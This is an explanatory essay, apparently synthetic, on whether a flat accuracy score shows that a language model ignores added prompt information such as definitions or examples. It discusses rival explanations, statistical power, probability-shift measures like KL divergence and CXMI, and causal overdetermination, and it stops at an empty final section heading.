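# Does an unchanged accuracy score show that a model ignores added information?

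## The inference and its premises

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text and then produces answers to the input users give it. People who build on such models steer them mostly by adding information to the input, such as a definition, guidelines, a few solved examples, an image, or notes from earlier work. To find out whether an addition matters, they usually compare the model's scores with and without it.

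Suppose a bus company uses a model to sort passengers' complaints into five categories, including delay, staff conduct and ticketing. The company tests the model on 200 complaints that staff have already sorted. At first the prompt (the text that goes into the model along with each complaint) contains only the category names, and the model agrees with the staff on 160 complaints, or 80%. Someone then adds a page of definitions to the top of the prompt, with a paragraph for each category, and the model again agrees with the staff on 160 of the same 200 complaints. Most people who see those two numbers will conclude that the model ignored the definitions.

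Accuracy here is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the answer key, in this case the staff's sorting. The baseline is the same model's accuracy on the same items without the added information. If adding the definitions doesn't detectably change the score, the response is flat. A baseline of 80% is well above the 20% expected from random guessing among five categories. The difference comes from prior knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training and can apply unaided. For example, the model was trained on many uses of the word "delay" before the company defined it.

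Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had the model Mistral-7B sort American news reports of protests into eight categories. Its F1 score, a measure related to accuracy that counts both missed and false assignments, was .665 with the category names alone and .658 with the full codebook, the written rules that human coders follow. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, the same change of prompt raised the model's score from .449 to .548. A model that gains from one codebook can therefore score about the same with or without another.

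### The argument written out

The reasoning from the flat score to the ignored definitions has three premises.

1. A model that used the information would answer differently.
2. Different answers would change accuracy.
3. Accuracy did not change.

Therefore the model did not use the information.

A model "uses" added information, in the sense meant here, if the content of that information affects its processing or output. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 3 has to be about the model's accuracy on complaints in general, and the company has seen only 200 of them, so the premise goes beyond reporting what happened.

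Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) also make this inference in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, each run in two ways, with 16 solved examples before every test question. When they replaced the labels in those examples with random ones, scores fell by 0 to 5 points, which they took as a strong sign that the models do not rely on the pairing of inputs with labels. This test compares correct content with scrambled content rather than presence with absence, but the logic is the same. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tested, and they did not claim that the models ignored the examples as a whole.

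### What else can leave a score flat

Four rival explanations compete with "the model ignored it", and each breaks the argument at a particular place.

| Explanation | In the complaints example | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | The definition of "delay" restates what the model already took the word to mean | 1: use would change the answers |
| Offsetting changes | The definitions correct 12 answers and spoil 12 others | 2: changed answers would change accuracy |
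| A limit set by something else | The staff missorted 40 complaints, and no reading of the definitions can match their key on those | 2, or 1 if the model cannot do the task at all |
| Too small a test | True accuracy rose from 80% to 83%, and 200 complaints cannot show it | 3: accuracy did not change |

Redundancy is hard to avoid in classification because whoever writes the definitions also picks category names that fit them. As Mishra and colleagues point out, names, definitions and examples normally imply the same answer, so a score cannot show which of them a model used. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested this with LAYA-TD, a small model that returns a probability for each option on a list. On three public classification tasks it scored 0.8487 with names and definitions together and 0.8559 after they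 deleted every definition. When they kept the definitions and renamed the options A and B, it still scored 0.7971, against 0.5690 with neither the original names nor the definitions, so it could evidently use the definitions. The authors conclude from these figures that it does not use them when a name is available, but a model that weighed both equally might also have scored about the same with and without definitions. A further test supports their conclusion better. When names and definitions contradicted each other, accuracy fell to 0.1357 because the model followed the names.

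Information can also be repeated within the same input. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which grey squares covered 25%, then 50%, then 75% of an image. Depending on the model, between 48.1% and 65.0% of answers stayed the same at every level. The paper warns against concluding that the model ignored the image in every such case, since the uncovered part may have been enough to produce the answer.

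Answers are a coarse measure of whether a model uses added information. If a definition raises the model's probability for "delay" from 0.7 to 0.9, it has affected the model, but the answer is "delay" both times. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, reran the random-label experiment and recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct label. When the model could do the task, random labels in the examples nearly always lowered that probability, including in some cases where accuracy hardly changed. A model can therefore use information, in the causal sense, without changing any of its answers.

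Offsetting changes do not affect premise 1, but they make premise 2 false. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked the model DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 questions about terms to which a document gives its own meaning. In one condition, the model first wrote its own explanation of the term without seeing the document, then answered with that explanation in the prompt. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.699 to 0.708, but 86 wrong answers became right and 79 right answers became wrong. The added text therefore changed whether the model answered correctly on more than a fifth of the questions.

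Averaging over several datasets can also hide an effect, more by diluting it than by cancelling it out. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, a 2022 reply to Min and colleagues, reports results for 17 datasets separately. On a hate-speech dataset, the model GPT-J scored as much as 80 points higher with correct example labels than with entirely incorrect ones. On other datasets the labels made almost no difference, and an average over tasks largely hid this variation.

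Accuracy scores can be limited from below and from above. Azizi and colleagues built a routing task with two options in which only the definitions contained the rule. The model Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing, under every version of the prompt. They call this a capacity floor and draw no conclusion from it, because testing a model that cannot do the task does not reveal what affects its performance. Kossen and colleagues suspect that some of the tasks behind the original random-label result were close to that floor. Errors in the answer key cap the score, as does any other obstacle that the added information does not remove. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, studied programs that repair software with a language model and receive notes from earlier work. Success rates stayed within 0.4 points of those for a version without notes. Yet the repair failed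 in 23.2% of the runs where an automated judge found that a note had helped. They observe that such a null result does not show whether the notes were redundant, ignored, or helpful at some steps and harmful at others.

That leaves the size of the test. With 200 complaints and an accuracy near 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two independent runs extends about 8 points either side of the observed value. The company saw a difference of zero, and its data are compatible with a gain of 5 points or a loss of 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 80% to 82%, it would need about 6,000 complaints in each run. (A paired comparison, which looks at the two answers to each complaint, usually needs fewer.)

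Medical researchers faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference. In one of their examples, a trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The investigators declared the treatments equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. In another example, only five of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack had reached significance. Pooled together, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, which researchers took a long time to recognise. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, raised the same objection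 to a study whose investigators concluded that removing the adenoids was ineffective against ear infections, although their data were compatible with an 18-point reduction in risk.

### How much a flat score weighs

None of this makes a flat score worthless. The slogan in Altman and Bland's title is too strong if one takes it literally, and a little probability theory shows why. Philosophers of science compare two hypotheses by asking how probable each of them makes the observation, a rule known as the law of likelihood. For the question here the comparison is a ratio:

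P(flat | not used) / P(flat | used)

A ratio of 1 means that the flat score favours neither hypothesis, and the further the ratio rises above 1, the more the score favours non-use. Suppose a change in the score is more likely when the model uses the information than when it does not. Since the score either changes or stays flat, a flat score is then less likely under use, and the ratio exceeds 1. Any test that can detect use therefore yields some evidence of non-use when the score stays flat, though not necessarily strong evidence.

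Two invented cases show how much the strength of this evidence can vary. In both, a model that does not use the added information produces a flat score 95% of the time. (The figure is below 100% because extra text can affect answers merely through its length or position, and because scores fluctuate.) In the weak case, a model that does use the information still produces a flat score 60% of the time, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A researcher who began at even odds should now put the chance of non-use at only 61%. In the strong case, a model that uses the information produces a flat score only 5% of the time, so the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the same researcher should move from even odds to 95%. A researcher who began 80% sure that the model was using the information would end at 28% for non-use in the weak case and 83% in the strong one.

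Nearly everything depends on the denominator, and the denominator is where the rival explanations go. Let *r* be the probability that used information changes no answers, and let *c* be the probability that the score comes out flat although some answers did change. Then

P(flat | used) = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *c*

Redundancy raises *r*. Offsetting changes, limits on the score and small tests raise *c*. Moderate values, such as *r* = 0.4 and *c* = 1/3, produce the 0.60 of the weak case. Reaching 0.05 requires both to be very small, for instance 0.02 and 0.03. Altman and Bland's trial of bleeding veins is an extreme case. It had a 5% chance of a significant result if the worthwhile difference existed. By the usual convention, a trial of two equal treatments also has a 5% chance of a significant result, so the ratio for the trial's "negative" result is 0.95/0.95, or 1.

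Nobody knows the denominator for a given prompt, so any ratio that uses it is also a guess. But researchers can get some idea of it by measuring how far the score moves on similar items when the information is known to be needed. These measurements vary widely. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes an exploratory run in which five commercial and open models answered 4,751 questions about images, once with the image and once without. Including the image raised accuracy by about 1 point on a set of medical examination questions and by 77 points on questions about scanned documents. *GeoPID* (2026) reports a similar spread within a single set of questions about diagrams. Replacing the real image with a blank one lowered the score by 3.9 points where the wording of the question was sufficient and by 35.4 points where the answer was in the picture.

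The same is true of definitions. On Wu and Xiao's 761 questions, providing the document's own definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 0.699 to 0.966. A model that stayed at 0.70 when given that definition would very probably be ignoring it or unable to apply it. But on ContractNLI, a public test of reasoning about contracts, definitions changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and on a clause-extraction task they changed the score by at most 0.3. On tasks like these, the score should stay about the same whether a model reads every definition or none.

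The bus company is much nearer to the weak case. Its category names are ordinary words, its definitions mostly repeat them, and it has 200 items. A better test would use a definition that the model cannot guess. For example, the company might count a late bus as a "delay" only after twenty minutes and file shorter waits under "other". If 60 of the 200 complaints concerned shorter waits, a model that used the everyday meaning would get most of those 60 wrong, provided the staff had sorted them by the company's rule. A model that applied the definition could gain up to 30 points, far outside the test's 8-point margin. If the score still stayed at its baseline, the company would have good reason to think that the definition had no effect.

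## What it means for a model to use an input

People who say a model used a page of definitions may mean any of five things. In the complaints example, each of the first four claims below can be true while the next one is false.

1. *The definitions reached the model.* The page is in the prompt, but the model gives every category the same probability as it does with a page of unrelated text of equal length.
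2. *They influenced the computation.* The model's probability for "delay" rises from 0.90 to 0.97, and it answers "delay" as before.
3. *They changed the answer.* The definition of "ticketing" mentions drivers, because drivers sell tickets on board. With the page in the prompt, the model moves a complaint about a rude driver from "staff conduct" to "ticketing", although the page puts rudeness under "staff conduct".
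4. *The answer adhered to them.* Following the twenty-minute rule, the model moves a twelve-minute wait from "delay" to "other". The employee who sorted that complaint had forgotten the rule and filed it under "delay", so the answer counts as wrong.
5. *The score rose.*

The later claims can also be true when the earlier ones are not. If a model would have sorted a forty-minute wait under "delay" without the definition, its answer agrees with the definition even if the definition had no influence. Xu and colleagues, who judge an agent's notes separately for information, use and consequence, observe that an action matching a note does not by itself show that the agent used the note. Agreement is therefore good evidence of adherence only on items where the model would otherwise have answered differently.

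Even a higher score does not guarantee that the content mattered. In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) discuss translation systems that receive the neighbouring sentences along with the one to translate. They cite earlier work which found that most of the resulting gains came from uses of the extra sentences that nobody could interpret, such as acting as noise that kept the system from fitting its training data too closely. They also note that the field has no clear definition of "context usage".

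### Influence as a shift in probability

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer before it produces one. Write *p*(*a* | *q*) for the probability of answer *a* to question *q*, and *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) for its probability once the information *c* is also in the prompt. The information influences the output if these two distributions differ. (This definition misses any change inside the network that cancels out before the output.)

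The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = Σ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) × ln [ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, across all answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, weighted by the new probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

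Suppose only two categories are possible and the definitions raise "delay" from 0.90 to 0.97. Then

KL = 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.90) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.10) ≈ 0.073 − 0.036 ≈ 0.037 nats.

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) applies the same two-outcome formula to pronouns, comparing how often a model writes a feminine pronoun with and without a given context.

This shift does not change accuracy if the model always picks the likelier category. But if the model samples its answers according to its probabilities, it will answer "delay" about 97 times in 100 instead of 90, and a large enough test could detect that. So whether this influence shows up in the answers depends partly on how the model is set to choose them, which is unrelated to the definitions.

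The size of the influence is also a poor guide to whether the answer changes. In another complaint, the definitions lower the probability of "delay" from 0.55 to 0.45. The KL divergence is only 0.020 nats, little more than half the previous figure, but this time the answer changes because the two categories were almost equally likely to begin with. A much larger shift may leave the answer unchanged if one category starts out far more likely than the other.

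### Measuring the model's own answers

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use this same divergence and call it the persuasion score of a context. Earlier researchers had mostly counted how often a model kept its original answer when the context contradicted it. Du and colleagues objected that this method only covers conflicts. A persuasion score also works when the context supports the model's original answer, as definitions usually do.

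They tested the score on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The questions covered 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages. For each kind, they took 100 entities, half of them invented, and wrote 600 short statements to place before the questions. Statements that mentioned the entity in the question should influence the model more than statements about something else, and they did. Depending on the model, the difference was significant for 95 to 100% of the kinds of fact with open questions and 83 to 100% with yes-or-no questions.

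The score tracked changes of answer less well. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, only 59% of topics with open questions, and 34% with yes–no questions, showed significantly higher scores for statements that switched the model's answer to the one they gave than for statements that left its original answer unchanged. Some of this mismatch is to be expected, because the size of a shift is only loosely related to whether the answer changes. The measurement is also limited because, to save computation, Du and colleagues looked only at the next token, the word or piece of a word that the model would produce next. If the two competing answers were "New York" and "New Delhi", the score might miss much of the difference between them, because both begin with "New".

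A question's susceptibility is its persuasion score averaged over many contexts. In theory, this average cannot exceed the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how uncertain the model is without the context. If the model chooses between two answers and gives one a probability of 0.90, the limit is 0.325 nats, and at 0.99 it is 0.056 nats. The score for a single surprising context can exceed the limit.

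KL divergence shows that the definitions moved the model's answers, but not which category they moved them towards. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the researcher name a target answer. Its targeted persuasion score is the model's distance from the target without the context, minus its distance with the context. The distance is the least work needed to turn the model's answer distribution into the target distribution, where the researcher sets how much work it takes to move probability between any two answers.

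The simplest version of the score is the change in the target's probability, which is +0.07 in the "delay" example. Other versions allow for near misses. Suppose a model rates films from 0 to 9, the target is 9, and a review moves the model from predicting 3 with certainty to predicting 7 with certainty. The simplest version gives 0, because the target's probability is still zero. A version that counts the distance between ratings gives 4/9.

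Nguyen and colleagues put a false statement before each of 500 questions about official languages. Some statements substantially raised the probability of the false answer, but the model still did not give that answer. In another test, they placed contradictory information at different points in a longer context. It influenced the model more at the start or end than in the middle. This pattern was visible in the targeted score but not in the answers alone.

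Two papers apply the same idea in practice. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) compares the distributions with and without context at every token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. For the shift from 0.90 to 0.97, it is about 0.011 nats. A low value suggests that the context is not changing the next token. The method also checks the gap between the two likeliest tokens, because the distributions can be similar even when neither clearly favors one token. *SCORE* (2026) tests the documents that a search step adds to the prompt. It removes one claim at a time and records how far the model's confidence in its own answer falls.

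### Measuring the correct answers

None of those scores depends on whether the answer is right. Fernandes and colleagues instead measure how much an earlier sentence contributes to a translation. One of their examples is the English passage "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb." The German word for church is feminine, so "it" should become *sie*, but a system given only the second sentence can't determine that.

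Their measure, conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI), compares the probability of a reference translation *y* with and without the context *C*, where *x* is the sentence to translate:

CXMI ≈ (1/*N*) Σ ln [ *p*(*y* | *x*, *C*) / *p*(*y* | *x*) ]

The sum runs over *N* reference translations. Both probabilities come from the same model, so a difference between two models cannot be mistaken for an effect of the context. In English-to-German translation, the first sentence of context had the largest effect, and further sentences added less and less. For models without extra pretraining, adding more English context eventually lowered the measure.

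CXMI is closer to measuring whether context helps a model than whether the model uses it. *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (2023) fairly interprets a positive value to mean that the context helps the model predict the correct words. If the context pushes the model towards the wrong pronoun, CXMI is negative, even though the model has used the context. CXMI can also be negative when the context moves the model from the reference translation to another that is just as good. To check CXMI, Fernandes and colleagues compared it with cases where a model chose the right translation only when it had the context. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.37, so the two are related but far from interchangeable.

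*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extends the measure from a whole test set to single sentences and words. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) lets the researcher choose any response, right or wrong, and measures how much the context changes that response's probability. In the ordinary sense, a context distracts the model when it makes a correct response less likely.

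The persuasion score and CXMI average the same logarithm, but the persuasion score weights each answer by the model's probability for it, while CXMI uses only the reference answer. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, derives the relation for single tokens. It subtracts the KL divergence from the gain on the token that occurred and shows that the difference averages zero if the tokens come from the model's own distribution. The two measures therefore agree on average when the model's probabilities are accurate.

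They can disagree sharply when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the definitions raise "delay" from 0.90 to 0.97 on each of 1,000 complaints, and "delay" is correct for 900 of them. Each correct item contributes ln(0.97/0.90), or +0.075, and each incorrect one contributes ln(0.03/0.10), or −1.204. Then

CXMI = 0.9 × 0.075 − 0.1 × 1.204 ≈ −0.053 nats.

Accuracy is 90% before and after the definitions are added, and the persuasion score is 0.037 on every complaint. The definitions influenced every prediction and made the model overconfident, but they changed no answers. Had "delay" been correct for 970 of the complaints, the definitions would have been an improvement, with a CXMI of +0.037, and accuracy would still not have changed.

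### Information that cannot raise the score

Even a perfect reasoner can use information and gain nothing in accuracy. This follows from a result in decision theory, the study of rational choice. In 1966, Ronald Howard developed a way for engineers to put a price on information, and a year later the statistician I. J. Good published a short general proof. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs Good's proof and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

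Someone has to choose one of several acts and may first make an observation that costs nothing. If she chooses without looking, she takes the act with the highest expected utility. If she looks, she can take the best act for each result separately. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability of result *k* multiplied by the expected utility of act *j* given that result. Good's proof rests on the inequality

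Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing at once. Looking first cannot lower her expected utility, because she could always disregard the result and choose as she would have without it. If the same act is best whatever the result, the two sides are equal and the observation has no value.

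To apply this to accuracy, let the acts be the possible answers, with a correct answer worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0. Expected utility is then expected accuracy. Suppose that 70% of complaints with a certain wording belong under "delay" and 30% under "staff conduct". Always answering "delay" is right 70% of the time. Suppose the driver's log is then added, and it contains one of two equally common entries. "Delay" is correct for 85% of complaints with the first entry and 55% of those with the second. The best answer is "delay" in both cases, so a perfect reasoner who reads every log still scores 70%. Yet the log provides 0.055 nats of information on average, and each reading changes the reasoner's confidence in "delay" by 15 percentage points.

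If the shares were 95% and 45%, the best answer after the second entry would be "staff conduct", which would be right 55% of the time. Her expected accuracy would rise to (95 + 55)/2, or 75%. The log can raise her expected accuracy only when it can change her answer.

Good's theorem rests on assumptions about the reasoner that may not hold for a language model. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, she must revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best act, and she must be certain beforehand that she will do both. Getting the information must also leave the facts unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film scene in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check. A language model may misread a definition or lose track of the complaint in a long prompt, so free information can lower its score. The other half of the result needs no assumption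 about rationality, because identical answers always get identical scores.

How useful the information is also depends on what the company does with the output. If it sends every complaint with a probability below 0.95 to a member of staff, a rise from 0.90 to 0.97 means the complaint is no longer sent, even though accuracy stays the same.

### When either cause would have been enough

Better measurement does not settle what "use" means when either of two pieces of information is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose a model has to categorize a passenger's complaint that the bus came forty minutes late. It can choose "delay" from the everyday meaning of the word or from the company's definition of the category. If the definition is deleted, the answer is still "delay". If the definition stays but the category's name is replaced with a meaningless code, a model that can apply the definition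 will still choose the same category. The answer changes only when both the name and the definition are removed.

Philosophers call this overdetermination and distinguish it from preemption, in which one cause acts first and stops the other from operating. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, notes that the exact meaning of the two terms tends to remain unclear, and offers definitions that do not presuppose any one theory of causation. In the standard example of preemption, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) repeats, Jim is both stabbed and poisoned, and dies. If the stabbing killed him before the poison could work, the poison was sufficient to kill him but played no part in his death. A model might likewise combine the everyday meaning with the definition, or it might reach "delay"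 before the definition contributed anything. Deleting the definition leaves the answer unchanged in both cases.

The problem also arises within the added information. If two retrieved claims each fully support the answer, removing either one alone will not lower the model's confidence, so the method in *SCORE* will give neither claim any credit.

On a counterfactual view, a model used an input only if its answer would have been different without it. By that test, the model used neither the definition nor the everyday meaning here, which leaves its answer with no cause. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) discusses a well-known case of this kind, in which Suzy throws a stone and shatters a bottle that Billy's stone would have shattered if she had not thrown. Suzy's throw still caused the bottle to break.

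A defender of the counterfactual view can look at probabilities instead of answers. If the definition raises the probability of "delay" from 0.90 to 0.97, the output depends on it. This reply works for many real prompts, but it fails when the probability is already 0.9999 without the definition. Another reply is to ask what would happen if the backup were unavailable. Some of the theories surveyed in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* go further and count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. The definition could then qualify even though the everyday meaning would also have been enough. But applying that criterion requires knowing that the definition would suffice, which deleting it cannot show.

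On a dispositional view, the model uses the definition if its answers would change to follow a different one. The company could test this by raising the threshold from twenty minutes to fifty and checking whether the forty-minute wait moves to "other". But a model can have this disposition without exercising it. A commuter who would follow her satellite navigation through a strange city may ignore it on the way home, even when it recommends the road she takes. The classifier that Azizi and colleagues tested could apply definitions, but this did not show whether it relied on them when it also had informative category names.

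On a mechanistic view, a model used the definition if the definition's content took part in the process that produced the answer. Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, looked for such processes by intervening inside models and blocking the paths along which information travels between words. They concluded that the models answered mainly from the retrieved text and relied very little on what they had learned in training. This view matches what people usually mean by "use", and it can in principle distinguish information that helped produce the answer from information that was present but played no part.

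It is hard to apply to a single answer, though. Blocking a path inside the network and checking the output is another deletion test, so the result can be ambiguous in the same way, because later parts of the network may make up for what the researcher removed. Observing the network without blocking anything has a different limitation. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave nine models passages from Wikipedia, some old enough to have been in the training data and some too recent. They compared each model's internal states with and without the passage in the prompt. The differences separated old passages from new ones with scores from 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based only on the probability of the text reached at most 0.60. But Yu and colleagues stress that the internal signal does not show which source the model used for any particular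 answer. A model that saw a passage in training could answer from memory, but it may still have taken the answer from the prompt.

When an answer is overdetermined, seeing it unchanged doesn't show whether the model used the input in the broad causal sense. What further evidence is worth collecting depends on why someone is asking. The bus company may revise its rules next month, so it mostly needs to know whether the answers would follow a new definition. A hospital that has to show that a recommendation came from the current guideline, rather than an older one in the training data, needs evidence about how the model actually produced it. If the bus company only wants a shorter prompt, it can delete the definitions and see whether anything changes, as long as future complaints resemble the ones it tested.

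## Changed answers under an unchanged score

How easily the answers that added information spoils can offset the ones it corrects depends on the baseline. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the items correctly without the information. The rescue rate is the share of its wrong answers that become right once the information is in the prompt, and the corruption rate is the share of its right answers that become wrong. The rescue rate applies to the 1 − *a* of items that the model got wrong, and the corruption rate to the *a* that it got right. Every rescue adds one item to the score and every corruption removes one, so

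change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × rescue rate − *a* × corruption rate

For any two runs over the same items, accuracy stays the same when the rescue rate divided by the corruption rate equals *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the baseline accuracy. This ratio is 4 at a baseline of 80% and 19 at 95%. The bus company's model got 160 complaints right and 40 wrong. If adding definitions corrected 30% of the wrong answers but made 7.5% of the right ones wrong, accuracy would not change, because each group contains 12 complaints.

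Adding the two terms instead of subtracting them gives the share of items that switched between right and wrong. On a task with two possible answers, this is also the change rate, the share of items whose answer differs between the two conditions. With five categories, the model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which raises the change rate without affecting either term of the identity.

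### Nine models and the definition of toxicity

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured both accuracy and changed answers while varying the definition of toxicity. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several from the Llama and Mistral families, on messages from five public datasets: two of tweets and one each of game chat, Fox News comments and forum comments. Each dataset has its own definition. Some require an attack on a group's identity, such as its race or religion, and others include any insult. For every dataset, each model labelled 1,000 messages as toxic or not and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

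The baseline prompt named the category without defining it. Other prompts added the dataset's own definition, four solved examples, or both. Six more supplied a definition from a different dataset. In two further conditions, a program called DSPy picked the examples that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of labelled messages.

Average accuracy was 80.3% at baseline, 82.0% with the right definition, 81.5% with examples and 81.6% with both. With the DSPy prompts, it was 80.2% without the definition and 81.5% with it. Casanova and colleagues report an average of 80.3% across the six wrong definitions, the same as the baseline, but their figures for the nine individual models average 80.0%. They also report a gain of 2.2% from the right definition, although the averages differ by 1.7 points. The 2.2% figure matches the gain for the six models they used in their regressions. Individual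 models varied more than the averages. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 76.7% to 80.1% with the right definition, and Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 83.3% to 82.2%.

Anyone who saw only the two figures of 80.3% might conclude that the models had disregarded the wrong definitions. The labels tell against that.

| Definition in the prompt | Breadth | Accuracy (%) | Labels changed (%) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
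| The dataset's own | varies | 82.0 | 11.3 | reference |
| Fox News hate speech | narrow | 82.6 | 17.5 | −7.2 |
| Twitter hate speech | narrow | 78.5 | 23.1 | −12.1 |
| GameTox toxicity | medium | 79.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 |
| OLID offensive language | medium | 81.9 | 10.9 | +5.1 |
| General toxicity | broad | 81.1 | 9.2 | +8.8 |
| Gaming toxicity | broad | 76.4 | 13.3 | +13.1 |

Bias here is the share of messages that the model called toxic minus the share that the dataset labels toxic. (The right definition is the reference and has no figure of its own, so the other values may be relative to it.) Models labelled too few messages toxic under the two narrow definitions and too many under the two broad ones. The highest and lowest bias values are about 25 points apart. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a model that ignored the definitions' content, so the wrong definitions are a clear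 case of information that models used without any gain in average accuracy.

Part of the flatness comes from averaging over six definitions, some of which helped while others did harm. But a single definition can show it too. Since each borrowed definition ran only on datasets other than its own, its accuracy in the table isn't strictly comparable with the 80.3% for all five. For six of the models, Casanova and colleagues give results by dataset, which allows a fairer comparison. With the Twitter hate-speech definition, these models' accuracy changed as follows:

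- Fox News comments: from 72.3% to 78.4%
- forum comments: from 70.5% to 73.0%
- game chat: from 90.2% to 85.0%
- the other set of tweets (OLID): from 75.1% to 74.3%

The four changes average to a gain of 0.65 points, though they come from the definition that changed the most labels. The gains and losses also make sense, because the Fox News dataset uses a similar definition, based on attacks on identity, whereas the game-chat dataset counts ordinary insults as toxic.

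Stated confidence did not reveal any of this. It averaged 87.0% at baseline and between 85.0% and 90.6% under the wrong definitions. Casanova and colleagues call this a critical calibration failure, but they concede that a model may be reporting how sure it is given the definition it received. In either case, users can't rely on a drop in confidence to spot a wrong definition.

### Errors that resist correction

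Casanova and colleagues conclude from the overall rescue rate of 34.8% that nearly two-thirds of baseline errors resist correction by prompting. This rate pools all the prompts that added something, including the wrong definitions, so it is not the rescue rate of the right definition. Because the task has only two answers, any wrong answer that changes becomes correct, so the rate is the share of wrong answers that changed for whatever reason.

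The identity shows how little corruption it takes to cancel such a rate. With a baseline of 80.3%, rescuing 34.8% of the errors adds 6.9 points, and a corruption rate of 8.5% removes them again. Depending on the model and the wrong definition, corruption rates ran from 2.2% to 21.0%. Mistral-Small-24B had the highest, under the Twitter hate-speech definition, which also rescued 73.7% of its errors. At that model's average baseline of 78.0%, these two rates would give

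0.220 × 0.737 − 0.780 × 0.210 ≈ −0.002

or a loss of 0.2 points with nearly a third of all labels changed. (This is only an illustration, since the rates come from four datasets and the baseline from five.) Casanova and colleagues note the same trade-off in general terms: the models that a definition could most easily correct were also the ones it could most easily mislead.

The rescue rate varied widely with the model's stated confidence. The prompts rescued 51.8% of errors made with 60 to 70% confidence, but 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. Rescues were also rare at very low confidence, but that group had fewer than 1,000 cases and consisted largely of fragments of game chat, such as "noob", that nobody could classify without the surrounding conversation.

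Repeated attempts did not help much. For six models, the researchers took 100 baseline errors per dataset. They then added solved examples, the right definition and a request to reconsider, one after another, while showing the model its earlier answers. After three rounds, the models had corrected 18.7% of the errors, and 8.5% of those they had made with more than 90% confidence. Seeing their earlier answers may have made the models less likely to change them. This design can't separate that effect from the effect of the prior knowledge behind those answers.

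To find out where the resistance comes from, Casanova and colleagues measured "definition-specific familiarity". They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used six text-comparison models to score how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Across 54 pairs of models and datasets, familiarity correlated with baseline accuracy at +0.41 after they controlled for the dataset. Three measures of how well a model could reproduce the dataset's texts from memory correlated at −0.15 to −0.19. Models therefore tended to do better when their own explanation of toxicity was already close to the definition, as one would expect if adding the definition is redundant for those models. When the right definition was in the prompt, the correlation fell to +0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, as one would expect if the definition supplied part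 of what the less familiar models lacked. The rise to +0.62 with solved examples is harder to explain. A correlation of +0.41 also accounts for only about 17% of the variation left after controlling for the dataset, too little to support the paper's claim that familiarity best explains performance. As Casanova and colleagues acknowledge, they did not manipulate familiarity, so the study can't show that familiarity causes accuracy.

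### What 1,000 items can show

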